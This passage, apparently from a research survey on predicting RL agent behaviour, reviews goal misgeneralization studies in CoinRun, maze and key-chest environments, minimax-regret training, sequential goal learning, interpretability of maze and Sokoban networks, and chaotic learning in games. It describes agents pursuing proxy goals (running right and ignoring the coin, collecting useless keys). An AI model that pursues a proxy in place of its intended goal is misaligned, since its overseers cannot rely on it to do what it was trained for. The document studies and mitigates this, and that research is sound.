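|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |

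Agents trained on 16,000 levels performed almost as well on new levels as on training levels in CoinRun, but in the mazes the gap was still nearly 12 points. The mazes have simpler rules and no monsters, so a level's simplicity is a poor guide to how many training levels an agent needs. The maze agents may have needed more levels because they had to remember what they had seen.

The gap also depended on things outside the task specification. With a smaller neural network, CoinRun agents trained on 16,000 levels solved only 88% of new ones. Making the agents' moves more random during training improved their results on new levels.

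Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In a separate experiment, agents always played the same sequence of levels and went back to the first whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but randomizing the sequence revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A forecast based only on their training scores would have badly overestimated them.

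The size of the gap doesn't show whether an agent has learned anything useful for new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, a maze game, agents trained for 25 million steps completed about 69% of their 200 training levels, while random play completed 35%. On new levels, the agents completed 30% and random play completed 32%.

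Keshari also found that results can depend on how the agent turns its learned probabilities into moves. In the game Miner, agents that drew their moves at random from these probabilities had an average return of 5.93 on new levels. The same networks got 0.60 when they always made the most probable move, less than the 1.17 from random play. These agents had trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for easy Procgen levels, and the difference may be smaller with more training.

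### The coin that moved

An agent can also fail on new levels by doing the wrong thing skillfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than agents had needed to close the gap in the 2018 experiments. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

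Going to the coin and going right earn the same reward in every training level, so adding more levels of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Going right is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but calls for different behavior elsewhere.

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects can hide the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, and a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

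When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failures fell by roughly two-thirds, and randomizing more levels reduced them further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A little variety helped less here than in CoinRun. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse continued to use the corner as a proxy for the cheese until that region was quite large.

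Two more of their experiments involved objects instead of places:

- In one maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape.
- In another, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

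The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler or more frequent than the intended goal. For example, agents find keys more often than they open chests. So even when a designer gives only a sparse reward, an agent may learn to pursue a more frequent event that usually leads to it.

PPO trains one part of an agent to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each situation, and in the CoinRun agent the two parts learned different proxies. The value estimate was highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. A forecaster who relied on the value estimate would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

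These failures differ from those of Charniak's gridworld agents, which often got stuck when the goal moved. To separate the two kinds formally, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was heading for some cell rather than following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was directly in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. The probability was 0.9999 for paths toward the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorized route. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

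### When is a proxy good enough for training?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a proxy goal can survive training even if some levels count against it. For a given true goal and proxy, they define two kinds of level:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese.
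- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than C below the best possible. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and never eat.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem is:

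If α ≤ ε, training can accept a policy that, after training, is optimal for the proxy but has an average true return more than βC below the best possible.

A policy that pursues the proxy in every level loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 100 of 10,000 training levels, and finding it is worth 1, without discounting. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an average return of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese on the way, averages 0.99. If the tolerance is 0.01, training can end with either mouse. If the cheese is then away from the corner in every level, the first mouse still averages 1 and the second gets 0.

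Average return can favor the wrong goal. A mouse that always looks for the cheese but gets lost in 2% of levels averages 0.98 in training, which is less than the mouse that ignores the cheese. A tolerance of 1% is realistic, since CoinRun agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels still failed on nearly 2% of new ones.

If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, the specification does not favor going for the cheese over going to the corner. If 1% of levels have it elsewhere, going for the cheese is the best policy, but its advantage is only 0.01. As with small action gaps, an exact solver would find that difference, but a learning agent may not. The theorem shows that the agent can end up with the proxy goal, but not how likely this is, which depends on what the network and training method learn most easily.

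### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train agents on the levels where they have the most regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In the example, the mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in 9,900 levels and 1 in the other 100, for an average of 0.01. Ordinary training keeps these proportions. In minimax regret training, a second program called the adversary chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, to make the agent's average regret as large as possible, while the agent learns to make it small:

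min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can restrict its choice to levels where the cheese is away from the corner. This raises the mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1, far above the tolerance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a return within ε of the best possible on every distribution the adversary could have chosen. The agent sees the whole level, so some policy has no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that optimum has an average regret of at most ε even on the worst distribution, so its average regret on the levels it meets after training can't be higher. If ε is 0.01, the mouse would lose at most 0.01 in return when the cheese moved.

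The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. It weakens if the agent sees only part of the level, because two levels can then look the same but require different moves, so some regret is unavoidable.

When the researchers trained agents on the levels where their return was lowest, the adversary chose unsolvable levels. In one maze environment, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels, and the agents did not learn to perform well in any level. Selecting for high regret excludes unsolvable levels, because even the best policy gets no return in them, so the regret is 0.

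Computing regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return for each level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is intractable in complex environments, so practical methods use approximations.

### Does it work in gridworlds?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three gridworlds of 13 by 13 cells with random walls:

- In "cheese in the corner", the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.
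- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish.
- In "keys and chests", most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy is to collect keys for their own sake.

Agents were trained with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, then tested on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralization until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner and chest environments and 1% in the dish environment. Below these thresholds, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn.

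The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. The first stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains on them. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner environment, every regret-based agent learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. When the researchers used a path-finding algorithm to compute exact regret, ACCEL performed very well in all three environments, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

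Exact regret is practical only in small worlds like these. A more realistic method estimates regret by treating the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent that rarely does well in levels with few chests never reaches the best possible return there, so its estimated regret stays low and the adversary doesn't select the levels that matter most.

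The regret-based methods had other failures. When distinguishing levels were very rare, the adversary seldom found any to store, and the less advanced methods learned the proxy. When training contained none, the adversary needed a way to create them. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese when editing a level still prevented misgeneralization. Some agents also had blind spots, particular cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere.

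Longer training helped only a little. In the dish environment with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

### Which goal should a forecaster expect?

A forecaster could find a shortest path in any of these mazes with a standard algorithm and often predict an agent's return on ordinary training levels fairly well. But the forecaster still wouldn't know which goal the agent will pursue when the cheese moves. The training levels don't settle this if α is 0, and if α is small, they favor the true goal, but perhaps too weakly for the agent to learn it.

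No general threshold defines a "small" share of unusual levels. A 2% share removed most of the failures in CoinRun, but it took about 10% in the corner maze.

The way the agent sees the maze can change the result, even when the task stays the same. In the dish environment, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids that show the positions of the walls, mouse, cheese and dish. The main experiments used six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the six to one, even ordinary training became fairly resistant to the proxy at small values of α. The extra copies add no information and don't affect the rules or rewards, but they make the dish easier for the network to learn about.

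Agents may also pursue more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment that left some goals unspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers call the choice between them "often inexplicable".

A forecaster can still narrow the possibilities by listing goals that fit the training levels and working out how an agent with each goal would behave in a new level. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle and an end wall the agent can pass through, an agent that learned to get the coin would stop in the middle, one that learned to reach the wall would stop at the wall, and one that learned to go right would pass through it. Each forecast is definite, but the list may leave out the goal the agent actually learned.

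Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent using such a list. A program by Aligned AI, where two of the five authors (Armstrong and Gorman) work, produced it from images of 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards. The list contained two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin", and a person picked the second. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, up from 59.1%. The person's choice supplied information that the 100,000 training levels did not contain. A forecaster who can't ask for such a choice needs other evidence about the agent, such as the order of its training or the inner workings of its network.

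## Can the training history or the trained network restore the forecast?

If the training levels don't determine which goal an agent will pursue, the order in which it learned its goals may help predict its choice. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on known sequences of goals and then giving them choices that training had left open.

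### Training on one goal, then another

Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids with random walls. Each contains a goal object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gives a reward of 1, every other step gives −0.1, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. The agents see the maze as an image and learn with PPO.

Three colors and four shapes make 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in total. They later trained 190 more agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, a second object with no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

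In the test mazes, each agent could go to either of two objects. The 24 objects, some with a color or shape that no training goal had, formed 276 pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

The agents could have chosen erratically, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

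1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs. So an agent that prefers red crosses to blue rings, and blue rings to black diamonds, will usually prefer red crosses to black diamonds too. But these scores come from watching the agent choose, so they don't yet let us predict its choices from its training.

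### Shape, persistence and order

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Earlier research found that convolutional networks, the type used here, tend to classify images by shape, so another kind of network might have different preferences.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature.

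When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was strongly drawn to red, but it was much less drawn to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red objects earns most of the reward as soon as the goal becomes a red cross, so it has little left to learn. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A dog that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

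The order of training matters when two goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came in the second stage rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Simulating the training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

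1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, which marks its color (out of four) and its shape (out of six).
2. Describe the agent by ten hidden numbers, w. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table that all agents share. S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Predict that the agent will choose object A over object B or neither with probability e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1).
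4. Start all ten numbers at the same value, w₀. For each training stage, change them in 100 steps of gradient ascent to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which is highest when p is one half. The numbers at the end of one stage are the starting point for the next.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the agents' actual choices, adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and repeat from step 4.

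The fit has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together. Once it is complete, forecasting a new agent requires only a description of its training stages.

The entropy term stops a goal's value from growing forever. Without a distractor, each stage moves the value of its goal to 1/τ, which is about 1.43 in the fitted model. The result of a stage is approximately

new w = w + (1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ

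The expression in the first parentheses is the gap between the goal's present value and 1.43. If the agent already values red, this gap is smaller for a red cross, so w changes less. With the fitted numbers, the formula gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
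| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. The table reproduces the blocking effect, since the cross is worth 1.63 to an agent that trained only on the red cross but 0.28 to one that had already learned to find the red diamond. When offered a red diamond and a red cross, the agent in the third row should choose the diamond 55% of the time and the cross only 36%. Few people would predict this from the last training stage alone, in which the cross was the goal.

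### How accurate is the forecast?

Brown and Young tested the method on training sequences that they had left out of the fit. In two harder tests, they fitted it to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage ones, and fitted it to agents without distractors and predicted those with them. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better:

| Forecast | Held-out sequences | Two-stage agents | Agents with distractors |
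|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The forecast for two-stage agents is the most impressive result, because the method had never been fitted to an agent that changed goals. Knowing the earlier stage helped the forecast a lot more than knowing which stage came first, so the order effects are real but account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

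When fitted to all the data, the method picked the more popular object in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The 79.0% is better compared with the 89.7% for scores based on an agent's own choices, because those scores also concern only the two objects.

Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices would still leave a divergence of 0.125, but using a separate value for every object would reduce it to 0.092.

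It is harder to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the training history. The only baseline that ignores history is uniform guessing, which is easy to beat. A forecast that gave every agent the average preferences of all the agents could beat it just by capturing their general liking for crosses. Each training sequence was also run with only one random seed, so the study can't separate a sequence's effects from chance, although similar sequences partly make up for this.

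The method also needs more than the task specification and training history, because finding S first requires training many similar agents and recording their choices. Brown and Young tested it only with PPO, one network design and at most two stages, and they list DQN and longer sequences as future work.

### What past behavior leaves open

More observations of an agent don't always make up for not knowing its training history. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much a forecaster can infer from behavior alone. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where the forecaster observed it.

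In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The forecaster has unlimited data on both treatments. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. They construct two internal models that fit all the earlier data equally well. Treatment 1 has the higher average utility in the first model (0.8 against 0.2), and treatment 0 has the higher average utility in the second (0.8 against 0.4). The forecaster can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

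They also derive exactly when a forecaster can rule out an action in the new environment. Ruling one out is more likely to be possible if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. In the medical example, the data rule out neither treatment.

They assume the agent's utility is known. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that training may also leave two different goals indistinguishable, in which case the forecaster has even less information. Examining the network could help with both problems.

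### Inside the maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner.

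The researchers first looked for a pattern in the mouse's behavior. They collected 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model with three distances was right in 82.4% of cases:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
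- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. An optimal mouse would respond to the number of steps but not the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The effect of straight-line distance suggests that the mouse responds partly to how close the cheese looks, though leaving out the third distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

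This forecast needs only the maze and a record of the mouse's past choices. It makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese", and its remaining errors are unexplained.

Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the location of the cheese.

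To check that the network used this information, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track it.

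The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

These experiments show that the network contains a usable representation of where the cheese is, but not that its choice between cheese and corner can be read from its activations. The 11 channels may record only the cheese's location, with the decision made elsewhere. The 82.4% forecast didn't use activations.

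### Reading plans in Sokoban

Researchers have come closer to reading an agent's intended moves in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a forecaster can't expect to solve large levels efficiently.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that has a memory arranged like the board and updates it several times before each move. Nobody programs the network to plan or gives it a model of the game.

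Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations. Their predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which suggests that the network used the time to refine a plan.

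To test whether these plans controlled behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations to represent a plan to take the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

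*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were unnecessary in a separately trained DRC network, because 59 of its 96 channels directly stored future moves. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Some channels predicted moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predicted later moves. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

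They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

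This explains some behavior that the task specification leaves open. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The network chose the first route because its weights for "down" were slightly stronger.

Understanding the mechanism also helps us identify a possible mistake that we wouldn't expect from the rewards alone. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the best policy takes the shorter of two otherwise equal paths. But the activations in the path channels don't reflect a path's length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose a longer path.

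They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks with different random seeds. They also strengthened the weights that extend paths, which let an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

### How much do the internals add?

Finding a plan in a network doesn't by itself show how much the plan improves a forecast, because the forecaster can also see the board. Bush and colleagues' baseline probes received only one square or a 3 by 3 patch of the board, which is too little to work out a route.

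Chung and colleagues, who compared plans and simulations, gave their predictors the whole board. Each predictor was a neural network trained on up to 50,000 of the agent's moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right. For MuZero, an agent that explicitly searches through future moves, accuracy was 40% when predictors had only the board and current action, and 87% when they also had the agent's plan.

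Access to a DRC agent's activations improved predictions only moderately. This doesn't contradict the studies that found plans in DRC networks. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor the activations without identifying the path channels, which store moves, and they trained their agent for 25 million steps, a tenth as long as Bush and colleagues trained theirs. A predictor that used only the path channels might do better, but neither of the 2025 Sokoban studies ran this five-action test.

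The DRC agent's activations also didn't help predict whether it would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The tile didn't affect the reward, so representing it would have done little to increase the reward. A forecaster may still care about such things, for example whether a robot will cross a flower bed on its way to a goal.

Running the agent in an accurate simulation of Sokoban gave even better forecasts than MuZero's plans did. But Chung and colleagues note that simulating a self-driving car this way would require predicting its camera images. Reading the car's plans instead would work only if its software makes explicit plans.

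Evidence from other environments is thin. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and they cite research that found look-ahead in a chess-playing network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network whose memory is laid out like the board, which makes it easier to interpret. They still inspected every channel by hand and could not interpret 21 of the 96.

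## When do the rules of a game tell us what several learning agents will do?

An agent alone in a maze has a best policy, though it may not learn it. When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes the simplest ones with a payoff matrix. This table has a row for each move one player can make, a column for each move the other can make, and both players' payoffs in each cell.

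Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price without knowing the other's choice. Row's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Column: high | Column: low |
|---|---|---|
| Row: high | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Row: low | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

A best reply is the move that earns a player the most against a given move by the other player. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if each player sticks to one move and mixed if at least one chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

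### Three games with two moves each

Each shop earns more by charging the low price, whichever price the other charges, so the low price is a dominant move. If the shops meet only once, we can forecast that both will charge the low price and earn 22 each, although they would earn 34 each if both charged the high price. The forecast requires only that each shop knows or learns which price earns it more.

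Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are playing a coordination game if each gets 1 when they keep to the same side and 0 when they don't. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are pure equilibria, and the rules don't favor either. Choosing between them is the problem of equilibrium selection. A single agent can take either of two equally good routes, but two drivers will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

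In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. If both show heads, Column does better by switching to tails. Row then switches to tails, Column switches back to heads, and Row does the same, which completes a best-reply cycle. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads half the time, so it predicts frequencies but not individual moves.

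These examples cover every two-by-two game without tied payoffs. Each player has four possible patterns of best replies, which makes 16 combinations, all equally likely if the payoffs are random and unrelated. In 12 of them at least one player has a dominant move, and there is exactly one pure equilibrium. Of the other four, two are coordination games and two cycle like matching pennies.

Learning agents don't always settle on one equilibrium, even when pure equilibria exist. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) simulated players who learned which strategy to use over many rounds. In Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different equilibrium, the most common result was a pair of strategies that alternated between the two equilibria, so a forecast of either one would have been right only every other round.

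### Each agent is part of the other's environment

To Row, Column's behavior is part of the dynamics. If Column showed heads 60% of the time forever, Row would face an ordinary MDP with one state, and always showing heads would earn an average of 0.2 per round. But as Row learns this, Column starts to lose and shifts toward tails, so Row has learned from play against an opponent that has since changed. The MDP that each agent faces therefore keeps changing, even though the payoff matrix stays fixed.

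This can make behavior very hard to forecast even in a children's game. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each tie gave the first player a payoff of ε and the second −ε, so one player's gain was always the other's loss. The players adjusted their frequencies continuously:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

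Here xᵢ is the frequency of move i, and both payoffs are averaged over the opponent's current move frequencies. Moves that do better than average become more frequent. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time, but the players did not approach it.

With ε at 0, the frequencies kept changing in a regular pattern. With ε at 0.25, they changed either regularly or chaotically, depending on where the players started. The first player always began by playing rock half the time and split the rest between paper and scissors. The motion was chaotic if paper started at 1%, 2% or 3%, and regular if it started at 4% or 5%.

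In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. From the 1% start, they grew at a rate of about 0.049 per unit of time, doubling every 14 units. Measuring the starting frequencies a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 140 units. The learning process involves no chance, so the payoffs, the learning rule and the exact starting point determine everything that follows, but nobody can know the starting point exactly.

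The average payoff is still easy to predict, because over time it equals the Nash equilibrium payoff on every path. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learning leads either to the Nash equilibrium or to chaos. Their reason is that if one player's behavior changed in a regular way, an opponent who could extrapolate would exploit it.

### Games with fifty moves

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves per player. They kept each game's payoffs fixed while the players learned by a form of "experience-weighted attraction", a rule that roughly matches how people learn in experiments:

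1. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ, called an attraction, for every move.
2. At each step, Qᵢ becomes (1 − α)Qᵢ plus the average payoff that move i would earn against the opponent's current strategy.
3. The player then chooses move i with probability e^(βQᵢ) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ).

The memory loss α determines how quickly the player discounts old payoffs. At 0 the player weighs all past steps equally, and at 1 it counts only the latest step. The intensity of choice β determines how strongly the player favors moves with high scores.

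In matching pennies, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the players' distance from it by √((1 − α)² + β²). The players spiral in toward even odds if this factor is below 1 and spiral out if it is above 1. When β is 0.1, play settles for any α above 0.005. When β is 0.5, α has to exceed 0.13, and when β is 1 or more, play never settles. We therefore can't tell from the payoff matrix alone whether these players will reach the equilibrium.

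Galla and Farmer kept β at 0.01 and varied memory loss and the correlation Γ (gamma) between the two players' payoffs. When Γ is −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and when it is 0, the payoffs are unrelated. Play tended to settle when Γ was near −1 and memory was short, and to cycle or become chaotic when Γ was near 0 and memory was long.

Describing both players' strategies takes 98 numbers, and the chaotic motion could involve many of them at once. In the most complex example, the probability of a move sometimes fell as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rose until the player chose it often. An observer could forecast motion in a few dimensions by finding past moments that resembled the present, but in many dimensions close matches are so rare that no realistic amount of data would be enough. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning method would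 lead to this kind of chaos.

A forecaster can still predict before play begins whether a game is likely to settle, using Γ from the payoff matrix and α and β from the learning rule. In experiments with people, α was about 0.03 times β on average, which could put real play in the chaotic region. But those experiments used games with few moves, so the comparison is uncertain.

### More players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players. When payoffs are unrelated, they calculate that play settles on a unique equilibrium only if

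α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and the payoffs are scaled to suit the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so larger groups have to forget faster to settle. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any memory loss at all is enough, but this is no longer true with three players.

The calculation assumes that each player has a very large number of moves. Sanders and colleagues could check it with 50 moves each for two players, but only four each for five players, because the payoff tables grow so quickly as players are added. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion payoffs. The predicted boundary was fairly accurate for two players, but with five, play settled with somewhat less memory loss than predicted.

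When payoffs are positively correlated and memory is long, there are many stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one the players reach, as in the drivers' problem but on a larger scale.

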